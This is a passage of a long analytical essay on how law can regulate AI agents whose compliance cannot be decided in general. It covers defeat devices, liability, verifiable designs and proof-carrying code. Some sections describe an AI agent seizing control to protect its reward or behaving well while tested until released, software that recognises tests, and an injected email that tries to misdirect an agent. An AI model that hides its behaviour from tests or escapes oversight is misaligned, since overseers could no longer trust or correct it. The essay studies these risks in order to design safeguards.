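Some legislatures have deliberately required more than anyone could yet do. The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required each state to produce a plan for meeting national air-quality standards, with a three-year deadline for the standards that protect health. According to the Supreme Court's decision in Union Electric v. EPA (1976), the Senate chose a strict deadline so that polluters couldn't plead that meeting it was infeasible. This approach, known as technology forcing, was meant to make polluters develop equipment that did not yet exist or seemed too expensive.

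Union Electric supplied power to St. Louis and much of Missouri. Its three coal-fired plants in the area were subject to the state's limits on sulphur dioxide, though the company had temporary exemptions at first. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notified the company that the plants were breaking the limits, and the company asked a court to review the agency's approval of Missouri's plan. It argued that low-sulphur coal had become too scarce and expensive, and that no reliable equipment existed for removing the sulphur. The unreliable equipment on sale would cost more than 500 million dollars, plus over 120 million a year to finance and run.

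The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge without deciding whether these claims were true. The agency had no power to turn down a state's plan as infeasible, so a court couldn't overturn the approval on that ground either. In a footnote, the Court observed that no plan is literally infeasible, since polluters "always have the option of shutting down".

This applies Gardner's point about avoidable activities to a company that could hardly stop operating. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but thought that cutting off a city's electricity might harm public health more than the sulphur would. He believed Congress would have chosen differently if it had foreseen such a case. Withdrawing a payments agent is much less disruptive, because people can pay the invoices by hand. But if hospitals or power grids come to depend on AI systems that nobody can verify, shutting those systems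 down will be as impractical as cutting off the electricity was in St. Louis.

The Court did not decide whether a company could plead impossibility if prosecuted, or whether the Constitution guarantees a chance to do so. Polluters could still ask the state for an exemption, governors could request extra time, and the EPA could consider good faith when it set a date for compliance. These options lessen Fuller's worry that officials must either punish the blameless or ignore violations, since officials can grant relief openly. Congress added more options in 1977, when many industrial plants were facing closure.

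Technology forcing can work. US carmakers protested that they could not meet the exhaust limits in the same 1970 amendments. They got a delay and weaker interim limits, but most of their 1975 models had catalytic converters, which remove much of the pollution. The only obstacles to cleaner coal plants were cost and ignorance, but a theorem rules out a universal test for the payment rule, so no legal pressure could produce one. A strict law could still push providers to invent agents that are easier to verify.

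### The ban on defeat devices

Car regulation is a closer parallel to AI because it bans a kind of software behaviour. US and EU law both prohibit defeat devices, which are parts or programs that make a car's pollution controls less effective in normal driving than in the official test. There are exceptions, such as protecting the engine from sudden damage. The prohibition is older than engine software, and Volkswagen paid a $120,000 fine over defeat devices in 1974.

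For engine software, the ban on defeat devices mainly concerns how the program controls the engine in different conditions, which is a property of its behaviour. The reduction used for the payments agent works here too, so nobody has a practical universal test for defeat devices.

Regulators relied on a laboratory test of car emissions, in which the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. From about 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the test. It monitored factors such as speed, air pressure, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test but mostly reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million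 cars worldwide had the software, and they passed their laboratory tests.

The people who exposed this were not looking for fraud. John German of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, expected American diesels to be relatively clean because US limits were stricter, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The organisation commissioned West Virginia University to test three cars on the road with a portable measuring system connected to the exhaust pipe. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

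The researchers published these results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator retested the cars and found little improvement. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay 4.3 billion dollars in penalties, on top of far larger sums to compensate owners and repair the damage.

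The regulators needed evidence about one engine program, not a method for analysing every possible one. They got that evidence by comparing the car's behaviour in two situations and withholding approval until the company explained the difference. Security researchers later found the switching code in the software.

The ban was enforceable, then, but for about six years it didn't stop the cars from polluting. Regulators have since made the tests harder to recognise. Within days of the scandal, the EPA announced that it would also test cars in conditions it did not disclose beforehand. The European Union, which had already been planning road tests, adopted rules for them in 2016 and applied them to new models from September 2017. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and the EU later reduced this to 1.43 times. A road test is still finite, and a program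 might recognise one from the driving style or the extra weight of the equipment, but these are much weaker clues than a motionless steering wheel in a laboratory.

The Volkswagen case is an imperfect model for AI because the company's engineers had written the device themselves, so the company could be sure whether it was breaking the law. An AI model can behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to, and its provider may be as surprised as the regulator. Punishing such a provider as if it had cheated would raise Hart's objection in full, but making it pay for the damage or refusing approval until it can explain a discrepancy would not.

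### Who loses when there is no verdict

A sound checker that always finishes must sometimes return "not shown", and the law has to specify what happens then. Under pre-market approval, the provider may not sell until it has demonstrated compliance, so it loses sales while compliance remains unproven. If the law instead lets everyone sell and provides for compensating victims afterwards, the people harmed by the product bear the loss first.

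Suppose providers submit 100 payments agents, of which 90 obey the payment rule and 10 don't. A sound checker approves 70 and returns "not shown" for the other 30, made up of 20 compliant agents and all 10 violators. If the law refuses these 30, firms lose the use of 20 compliant agents. If it admits them, 10 violators go on sale. Refusal is the better policy if the average violator does more than twice as much harm as the average compliant agent does good. That is plausible for an agent that can empty a bank account, but not for one that occasionally misfiles an invoice. The better policy therefore depends on the amount of harm and the number of violators submitted, neither of which can be derived from Rice's theorem.

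Most real regulatory systems combine approval in advance with penalties afterwards. Carmakers, for example, need approval before they sell a model and can be penalised later if it turns out to break the rules. Regulators were wrong to grant Volkswagen's first approvals, but the company still needed new ones each year, which gave the regulators their strongest leverage. They would have similar leverage over a provider of AI agents that needed new approval for every major version.

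After-the-fact liability avoids much of the undecidability problem because it concerns an act that has already happened. If the payments agent makes a forbidden payment, the bank's records show the amount, and the firm can check whether anybody approved it. The court doesn't have to consider what the agent would have done with every other invoice.

Liability has a different weakness in that it can come too late. A provider may be bankrupt by the time a court rules, or the damage may be too great for anyone to repair. Brennan worries that legal remedies would be ineffective against a superintelligence without ethical restraints, but even a faulty system that controls a chemical plant could do more damage than its maker could pay for. In such cases there is a strong argument for requiring proof or approval first, even if that means refusing some safe products.

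### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses in some detail cases where no verdict is available. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for professional purposes. A firm that lost 50,000 euros to its payments agent would have to rely on its contract or on national law. A better example for the directive is a household robot that drops an elderly woman while helping her out of bed.

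Someone who sues a manufacturer over an injury caused by its robot must prove that she was injured, that the robot was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. She doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A robot is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Proving a defect may be the hardest part, since a neural network that she can't examine controls the robot's movements. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

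A further presumption applies when, even with the disclosed evidence, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. If the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume that there was one, and it can presume the causal link in the same way. The manufacturer may then try to prove the opposite.

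The woman could not win just by citing Rice's theorem. The theorem does not show that this robot is likely to be defective, because it applies to a class of programs that includes those running perfectly safe robots. She would need ordinary evidence, such as the robot's logs or reports of similar falls.

Under the development risk defence, the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. A provider might argue that nobody could have discovered the robot's defect because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary robot is safe.

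That plea confuses finding a defect with proving that there is none. Someone who ran the robot in the right conditions for long enough would have seen it drop a person. It may be impossible to prove that a robot without defects has none, but the manufacturer of such a robot doesn't need a defence.

A more careful provider would leave the theorem aside and argue that no feasible amount of testing would have found the fault, perhaps because the robot fails only with one rare combination of lighting, floor and posture. Courts have considered similar arguments under the older directive of 1985, whose defence had much the same wording. In 2001 the English High Court heard claims from more than a hundred people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which. The court rejected the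 defence because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect it in a particular bag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached the same conclusion in 1995 about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a fine crack.

If other courts follow this reasoning, a provider that pleads undecidability would damage its own case. By arguing that no test finds every dangerous robot, and that experts have known this since the 1950s, it would admit that the risk was known. These are national rulings, and a court elsewhere could hold a manufacturer liable only if it could have discovered the fault in the particular product. But that reading is harder to defend for AI, because under the new directive's preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

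The defence could still succeed if a kind of failure was new to science. Researchers reported in 2013 that changes to an image too small for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. A company whose product had injured someone because of such a misclassification in 2010 might have had a good case. The standard is demanding because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the company knew. The new directive also extends the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by sending it updates, so a company can't rely indefinitely on what was unknown on the day of sale.

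Governments can also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive, so manufacturers there have long been liable for defects that nobody could have discovered.

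## Requiring designs that can be checked

Liability lets providers build what they like and pay for the damage afterwards. A legislature that wants to act before damage occurs can license only systems from a class whose compliance a regulator can check, and accept that some harmless systems will never get a licence.

### What the regulator must admit

Pérez-Acle gives an exact condition for when this works. Let P be the set of all agents that obey the rule, O the set of agents that the law obliges the regulator to approve, and A the set that the regulator actually approves. The regulator does its job if

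O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The approved set must contain every agent the regulator is obliged to admit and no agent that breaks the rule. The regulator may approve or refuse any other compliant agent.

A regulator that must decide every application can meet this condition exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. If it may leave some applications pending forever, a confirmable set between them is enough. If the law gives every compliant agent a right to approval, O equals P, so A must also equal P. For the payment rule, P is neither decidable nor confirmable.

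The task becomes easy if the law guarantees approval only to agents built on a published template, in which a standard routine is the only code that can send money. The regulator could recognise every such agent by its form, regardless of which invoice reader the provider attached to the routine.

Making O smaller is not enough by itself. Suppose the law gives small firms a right to approval for every compliant agent, and lets the regulator refuse anyone else. The regulator may now refuse infinitely many compliant agents, but it still faces the original problem with every application from a small firm. Pérez-Acle proves in general terms that no procedure can meet an obligation of this kind. The right to approval therefore has to depend on something the regulator can check about the design.

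A legislature could also adopt a rule that is easier to confirm, like the earlier duty to send the auditor a test message, but this would not be a substitute for the original rule. An agent can send a flawless message and then pay out 50,000 euros.

The number of harmless systems a licence refuses depends partly on how crude the check is. Pérez-Acle measured this on simple machines with three to five states. The simplest check admitted a machine only if none of its states performed the forbidden action. It admitted 71.9% of the 1,850 compliant machines with three states, but only 47.3% of the compliant machines with five. A larger machine has more states that it might never reach, and the check refuses the machine if any of them performs the forbidden action. For the confidentiality rule, a check that admitted only machines that publish nothing did worse, admitting 35.3% of compliant machines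 with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

A perfect check exists for machines this small, so undecidability did not make these losses unavoidable. Better checks can also avoid much of the loss from a crude one, though not equally for every rule. The same sound methods certified 98.2% of Pérez-Acle's short programs as free of forbidden actions but only 42.6% for confidentiality, even excluding programs whose status remained unresolved.

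### Software that already works this way

Linux, the operating system on most servers, lets administrators load small programs into its kernel, the core that controls the machine. These programs can filter network traffic, for example. A faulty one could crash the computer or expose its memory, so the eBPF verifier checks each program before the kernel runs it.

The verifier follows the possible paths through the program one instruction at a time and records which values each variable could have. Suppose a program reads a one-byte number from the network and uses it as an index into a table of 100 entries. The number could be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a test that skips the lookup for numbers above 99, the lookup can only use values from 0 to 99, and the program passes.

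Programs may call only certain kernel functions and may not run indefinitely. In return, the kernel's users get a guarantee that an approved program will finish and won't access memory that doesn't belong to it. The guarantee doesn't cover the program's purpose, so a program that blocks all network traffic can be approved.

The verifier rejects some harmless programs. Suppose a program takes a number n, computes n² + n, and reads forbidden memory if the result is odd. The result is always even, but the verifier's record still allows for odd values, so it rejects the program. Programmers often have to rewrite harmless code until the verifier accepts it. The restrictions have loosened, however. Until 2019 the verifier rejected every program with a loop, but it now accepts loops that it can follow to the end within a fixed limit.

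An error in the verifier is much more serious than an unnecessary refusal. At a hacking competition in 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul gained full control of a Linux computer by exploiting a mistake in how the verifier calculated ranges of values. A regulator that relies on a checker therefore needs good evidence that the checker is sound.

Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run programs that hold and transfer money, limits how long those programs can run. Every instruction has a price in units called gas. Under the specification of early 2025, adding two numbers costs 3 units and permanently storing a new number costs at least 20,000. The user who starts a program sets a maximum amount of gas and pays for what the program uses. If the gas runs out, the program stops and the network reverses its effects, but the user still pays.

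Every run therefore ends, even if the program contains an endless loop, and nobody has to solve the halting problem. However, users must split up long computations or do them elsewhere, and some legitimate runs fail because the user allowed too little gas.

The limit doesn't ensure that a program does what its owners want. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than 50 million dollars, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's program sent out money before it updated the investor's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly within the gas limits. A limit on each run also doesn't determine what a program will do over many runs, because the program can store its progress and continue next time, like the earlier agent that ran program Q for n steps after the nth invoice.

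A programming language can rule out a whole class of errors. *Accountable Algorithms* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. An attacker could send a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory. Anyone could read the code, but the mistake went unnoticed for two years. Even the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what they searched for. In a memory-safe language such as Java, programmers can't make this mistake, because the program checks every access against the real size of the data. Many programmers still choose other languages, mainly for speed.

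A check that stops a program can also cause trouble. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a number in its navigation software proved too large for the space assigned to it. The programming language, Ada, detected the error, but nobody had written code to handle it, so the navigation computers shut down in flight.

A sandbox limits what a program can access. WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers and elsewhere, gives a program no access to files or networks unless the surrounding software supplies it. If the payments agent writes small programs to add up invoices, those programs can run in a sandbox that gives them no way to send money, whatever they compute. A wrong total could still lead the agent to request the wrong payment.

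### A lottery that outsiders could check

Some rules about fair procedure are also easier to check if engineers plan for checking from the start. The main example in *Accountable Algorithms* is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries with few recent immigrants to the United States. The State Department groups applicants by region, puts each group in random order and takes the required number from the top of each list.

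Some applicants suspected that the lottery favoured friends of the US government, and this suspicion could expose winners to reprisals at home. Programming errors also spoiled the first results of the 2012 lottery. Publishing the code would not have settled the doubts, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Publishing the applications would also have violated the applicants' privacy.

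Joshua Kroll and his co-authors proposed a redesign:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a cryptographic commitment to its code. This works like a sealed envelope, which hides the contents but prevents the department from changing them later.
2. The department publishes a similar commitment to the applications.
3. It combines random numbers from several sources, such as a public ceremony and independent organisations, into one starting number. The code derives all its random choices from this number, so the same inputs always give the same winners.
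4. With the results, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the committed code produced these winners from the committed applications, without revealing either.

The redesign restricts the software to recorded inputs and reproducible random choices so that outsiders can check that the department followed the procedure it announced. Undecidability does not prevent this check, because the proof concerns a single draw that has already finished. An auditor would also have to check that the code follows the immigration statute.

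The proof would not show that all the applicants were real. The department could invent applicants and give the visas they win to its favourites. Preventing this takes further techniques, which researchers have developed for electronic voting. A proof that the department followed the correct procedure also cannot show that a lottery is a good way to hand out visas.

Machine learning fits this scheme less well, because nobody writes the decision rule directly. Someone must first choose a precise property to check. A lender's software could, for example, repeat each credit decision for an otherwise identical applicant of the opposite gender and confirm that the results match. But the software could pass this test and still disadvantage women by favouring people who have stayed in one job for a long time, if women more often leave jobs to have children.

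### AI built to stop

Melo and colleagues want AI developers to use two of these ideas, proven components and a limit on computation. A language model might never produce the token that marks the end of its text, so developers already cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent can still run forever by calling the model repeatedly, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole agent. When the count reaches its limit, the agent enters a final state that it cannot leave.

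They argue that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if agents must halt within a fixed number of steps, since that also limits how much input they can read, but not if they are only guaranteed to halt eventually. Pérez-Acle proves that, even for programs that always return an answer, no algorithm can always determine whether a program returns 0 on every one of infinitely many inputs.

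Even with a fixed limit, a checker may have far too many cases to go through. Melo and colleagues suggest allowing only about 32 final states, so that experts can examine each one. This helps with checking the agent's final state, but not the enormous number of things it could do before reaching it. They also acknowledge that halting does not guarantee alignment. For example, an agent that immediately pays out 50,000 euros and then stops meets the halting requirement.

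Stopping also has to be final. A firm whose payments agent stops halfway through the month's invoices will restart it. If the agent's memory carries over between runs, the restarts form another loop, and the limit on each run no longer bounds what the agent can do overall. A licence would have to cover the memory an agent keeps between runs as well as how long each run lasts.

As an alternative to the counter, Melo and colleagues mention penalising a system for running too long, by more than the highest reward it could ever earn. This is a much weaker safeguard, because training doesn't guarantee that the system will respond to the incentive to stop, whereas a counter stops it regardless.

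Building from proven parts, as described earlier, yields infinitely many compliant systems, but a regulator may not be able to recognise them. Pérez-Acle points out that being able to generate a set mechanically doesn't mean being able to decide what belongs to it. The provider would therefore have to submit a record of how it assembled the agent, so that the regulator could check each step. Proven parts are also scarce. Nobody has a proof that a large language model will behave well, so for now the proven parts have to go around the model.

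### A payments agent that a regulator could license

A regulator that cannot verify the language model inside the payments agent can still set conditions for the rest of the system:

- The model can act only by filling in one of three forms, which look up a supplier, ask a person for approval or request a payment.
- The payment form has fixed fields for the payee, the amount in cents, the invoice number and the approval number.
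- Only the checking routine has the password to the bank account, and the agent cannot change that routine or create approvals.
- Any program the model writes runs in a sandbox, with a time limit and no network access.

Programmers would call these forms typed actions, because each field accepts only one type of data. The model can still write anything, but text that isn't a valid form has no effect. The regulator can check these conditions by examining the software around the model, without predicting what the model will write.

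This design also makes tests more informative. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that if an analyst can show that a program treats a whole class of inputs alike, testing one of them is enough. Once the regulator has shown that the routine treats all unapproved amounts over 10,000 euros alike, it needs to test only one of them.

The conditions exclude some harmless agents. A model that had the bank password might never misuse it, but the provider couldn't get a licence for that design.

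In *Intent-Driven Computing*, McCann (2026) builds the gateway described earlier into a programming language. Programs in this language can affect the outside world only by issuing "intents", data that describes a proposed action. The gateway allows each intent, denies it or refers it to a person, and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering. An agent that calls another agent cannot give it wider permissions than its own.

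McCann supports the design with 454 computer-checked theorems, including one that a program cannot act without the gateway's permission. McCann also compared the formal model with the working software on more than 70,000 random inputs. Early on, this work exposed a mistake in how the software classified permissions, which ordinary tests could not detect. The proofs still depend on the operating system, the hardware and the software that runs the programs.

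In a simulation, an agent handled 200 refund requests and issued 847 intents. The gateway allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. McCann replayed the intents with a refund limit of 1,000 dollars instead of 500, and 89 of the 312 denied intents would have passed. A regulator could use such replays to estimate how many actions a strict limit blocks. But they don't show what the agent would have done next if those refunds had gone through. The study also doesn't establish how many of the denied actions were legitimate, so it is unclear how much useful work the rules prevented.

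McCann acknowledges that a harmful plan can consist entirely of permitted actions. The payments agent could send 50,000 euros to a fraudster in five payments of 10,000, none of which breaks the payment rule. The routine could stop this by also enforcing a daily limit for each payee, but it could not check whether a single invoice for 9,000 euros was genuine, because nothing on the form would show that.

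The licence should also fix the list of tools. In the earlier paper, *The Two Boundaries*, McCann warned that each new tool adds combinations of actions that nobody planned for. If the firm later gives its agent a web browser, the agent may be able to log in to the bank's website and pay without filling in a form.

### Banning agents that nobody can safely test

Limits on an agent's tools may fail if the agent is clever enough to get round them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that the law should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The term covers algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period.

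Their main concern is reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn it a reward. If people might withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to stop them, and the most reliable way may be to take control away from humans altogether. Testing is unlikely to show whether an agent would do this. Giving it a real chance to escape is dangerous, and if it recognises that the chance is fake, it has an incentive to behave well until its release. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen added that we would learn nothing about agents that can't be fooled from years of successful tests on those that can.

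This problem is separate from undecidability. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that a particular planning agent is safe, but nobody has such a proof or knows of a valid test to use instead. Cohen accepts that some of these agents would be harmless, even "magnificent", and would relax the ban once researchers could show which ones are harmless.

Cohen's argument that such an agent would probably seize control depends on several assumptions. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do and gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must also consider it possible that tampering with its own reward would benefit it, and be able to test this with little loss. Finally, a takeover must be possible.

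An agent with a short horizon would have much less reason to seize control. Cohen has proposed such an agent, which works with a person in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside afterwards can affect that reward. The design would be inconvenient for many businesses, because the agent could not deal directly with the outside world.

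A ban gives a regulator less assurance than a licence for approved designs. Under the licence for payments agents, a new design is illegal until the regulator approves it. The ban proposed by Cohen and colleagues would allow any design outside the forbidden class, without anyone having to show that it is safe.

Deciding which systems fall within the class is also difficult. Whether a program in effect makes long-term plans is a property of its behaviour, so no test can determine this for every program. Cohen's definition partly avoids the problem by referring to what an algorithm is designed to do, which a regulator can investigate through training code and company records. For capability, Cohen suggests using proxies. An obvious proxy is the computing power used in training, but it would include some harmless systems and miss dangerous ones that developers had trained more efficiently.

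In the interview, Cohen said the chatbots of 2024 were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that owed most of their ability to imitating human text. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so a ban meant for future systems could affect commercial products sooner than its proponents expected, depending on where the law set the capability threshold.

### Lost abilities and evasion

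The loss from restricting a payments agent is small, because the firm mostly wants its bills paid. The loss would be much greater for a general assistant, which people value for doing things that nobody listed in advance. Regulators can reduce the loss by adding designs to the approved class once they learn to check them, as the Linux developers did with loops, but they can never eliminate it. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound checker for the payment rule leaves out infinitely many compliant agents, although most of them may be programs that nobody would want.

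A strict licence also gives people a reason to evade it. A provider could market its payments agent as a general assistant that can also pay bills. A firm that finds the approval process slow could give an unlicensed agent an employee's bank login. Someone who wanted a long-term planner could take a model that plans only a day ahead and run it repeatedly, passing each day's notes to the next run. Each component might be legal, so the law would have to apply to the assembled system, including its memory.

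Evasion is harder when the checker controls the only place where a program can take effect. An eBPF program that fails the check cannot run in the kernel, whatever its author calls it. Governments have no such control over AI systems in general, since people can run many of them on their own computers, but they have some control over particular actions. If banks accepted automated payments only from approved checking routines, an unlicensed agent with a stolen login would have to pose as a human customer, a kind of fraud banks already have experience detecting.

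## Requiring a mathematical proof of compliance

Under a licence for approved designs, the regulator has to know in advance which designs are safe. A legislature could instead leave the design to the provider and require a mathematical proof that the agent obeys the rule. Rice's theorem limits what an algorithm can work out from a program's text alone, so it doesn't rule out a provider submitting a proof along with the agent.

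### Finding a proof and checking it

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can check a proof by confirming each statement in turn, a process that always ends. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention a checker that is only 300 lines of code long and can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics. Finding a proof is much harder, because the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with their length, and for some compliant agents no proof of compliance exists.

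The law can leave the search for a proof to the provider. The authority then receives a program and a proposed proof, and an algorithm can always decide whether that proof is valid for that program. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has a valid proof, but the authority doesn't have to answer that question. A provider that hasn't found a proof can't sell its agent.

### Proof-carrying code

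The computer scientist George Necula developed this division of labour for software in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. It works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a policy that programs must satisfy, such as the payment rule.
2. The author writes a program. A standard tool reads the program and produces a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program satisfies the policy.
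3. The author finds a proof of this statement and sends it with the program.
4. The recipient runs the same tool on the program it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting statement.
5. If the proof is valid, the program may run.

Suppose the payments routine reads, "If the amount is over 10,000 euros and there is no valid approval, stop. Otherwise pay." The statement to prove is that whenever the routine pays, the amount is at most 10,000 euros or there is a valid approval. The proof is short. The routine pays only if "over 10,000 euros and no valid approval" is false, so at least one of those two conditions must be false. If the programmer had typed 100,000 by mistake, the statement would be false for an unapproved payment of 20,000 euros, and no proof would exist.

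The recipient doesn't have to trust the author. The statement to be proved comes from the program that arrived, so a proof written for another program will pass only if it also proves that statement, in which case the program that arrived is safe anyway.

A supplied proof can also allow programs that an automatic checker would reject. For example, the eBPF verifier in Linux rejects the earlier program that reads forbidden memory if n² + n is odd. Under proof-carrying code, the programmer could prove that n² + n is always even, because it equals n(n + 1) and one of two consecutive integers is always even.

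### Compliant agents without a proof

A requirement to prove compliance still excludes some compliant agents. One is the agent described earlier, which searches for a proof of its own compliance, and Pérez-Acle explains why there must be infinitely many others. If there were only finitely many, someone could add them to the approved list by hand, and the proof system and the list together would confirm every compliant agent, which is impossible.

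For this rule, however, a provider that has no proof that its agent always obeys, even though it does, can add a routine that checks each payment and blocks forbidden ones. The combined agent is easy to prove compliant. Since the original agent never attempts a forbidden payment, the routine never blocks anything, and the firm gets the same payments as before with a tiny delay. The duty therefore excludes some ways of writing an agent without excluding any useful behaviour. This works because the routine can recognise a forbidden payment when the agent requests it. It would help much less with a rule whose violations appear only when someone compares hundreds of payments.

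### A proof for every action

It is hard to prove that an agent built around a language model will comply in everything it ever does. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) therefore ask for a proof for each action. Their agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents and is the agent's only connection to the outside world. Whenever the agent tries to act, the Airlock works out what must be true for the action to respect the contract, and the agent has to prove it.

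In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may spend up to 2,000 euros, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a language model that both sides chose beforehand. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Because the hotel has no rating yet, the agent cannot prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock blocks it. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock also blocks this, without having to detect that the email is a trick.

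A payments agent could work under a monthly budget in the same way. For each payment, it would prove that the total, including the highest possible fee, stays within the budget, so nobody would have to set a limit on individual payments. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's rules hold for every agent, even a malicious one, if certain assumptions about the Airlock and its tools are true. They have not tested whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to get much work done, and an agent that can't find them leaves the bills unpaid, although it does no damage.

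### Provably safe and guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply proof-carrying code far more widely. They propose requiring the makers of powerful computer chips to ensure that their hardware refuses to run any program without a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. They compare this to drug approval, which puts the burden of proof on the company to show that its product is safe before selling it. However, drug regulators rely on clinical trials rather than mathematical proofs, and they accept some side effects.

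Some proponents of provably safe AI don't expect anyone to prove much about large neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy. They propose using neural networks to discover useful methods, then having other AI systems rewrite those methods as ordinary code that is easier to verify. Nobody has yet done this for anything like a whole language model.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a proof of safety must have a flaw. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of the axioms has a proof, and on the fact that computers have finitely many states. For a closed machine with fixed memory, they are right in principle, because a list of every state the machine can reach would serve as a proof. But even for a very small machine, that list could be far too long to write down. With unlimited memory the claim is false,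 and the agent that searches for its own proof is a counterexample. The lack of a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell, sets out a more flexible version with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. For the payments agent, it might include the assumption that the bank carries out each instruction exactly once. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The result may be a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation. Above some level of risk, developers would have to provide such a guarantee before using the system.

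The strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system with a proof will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 10,000 payments, this lower bound is about 99% if ε is one in a million. If ε is one in a thousand, it is less than 0.01%, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

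The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme called Safeguarded AI, led at first by David Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to demonstrate that the most advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work. ARIA has since narrowed the programme, and its *Funded projects* lists Technical Area 2, which covered general-purpose safeguarded AI, as cancelled. To explain the change, ARIA (2025) said that AI was changing society sooner than expected and that work on information technology gives quicker feedback. It also cited an American military research programme that had made software meaningfully more secure through formal verification.

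By 2026 Nora Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers already know how to write specifications. The broader plan's main public funder now expects more from verified software than from proofs about what a general AI system will do in the world, though this doesn't show that the plan was impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware mandate has not become law in any of the jurisdictions discussed earlier.

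### AI that writes the proofs

Their forecast about proofs has been much more accurate. In 2023 they expected AI to find proofs about software far faster than people could, although no system could do so reliably at the time.

One sign of progress is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news reported that it has passed computer checking. Another sign is the set of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, around 45% of them came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Three of those without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

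AI can now prove useful things about software too, even though software, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, rarely comes with a precise statement of what it should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines. Work of this kind used to take experts years. The proofs are about the compiled code that the computer runs, so they don't depend on the software that translated it from the programmers' version. No person could read proofs this long, but a computer can check them. A regulator could likewise accept a very long proof about a payments agent without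 understanding how the AI had found it.

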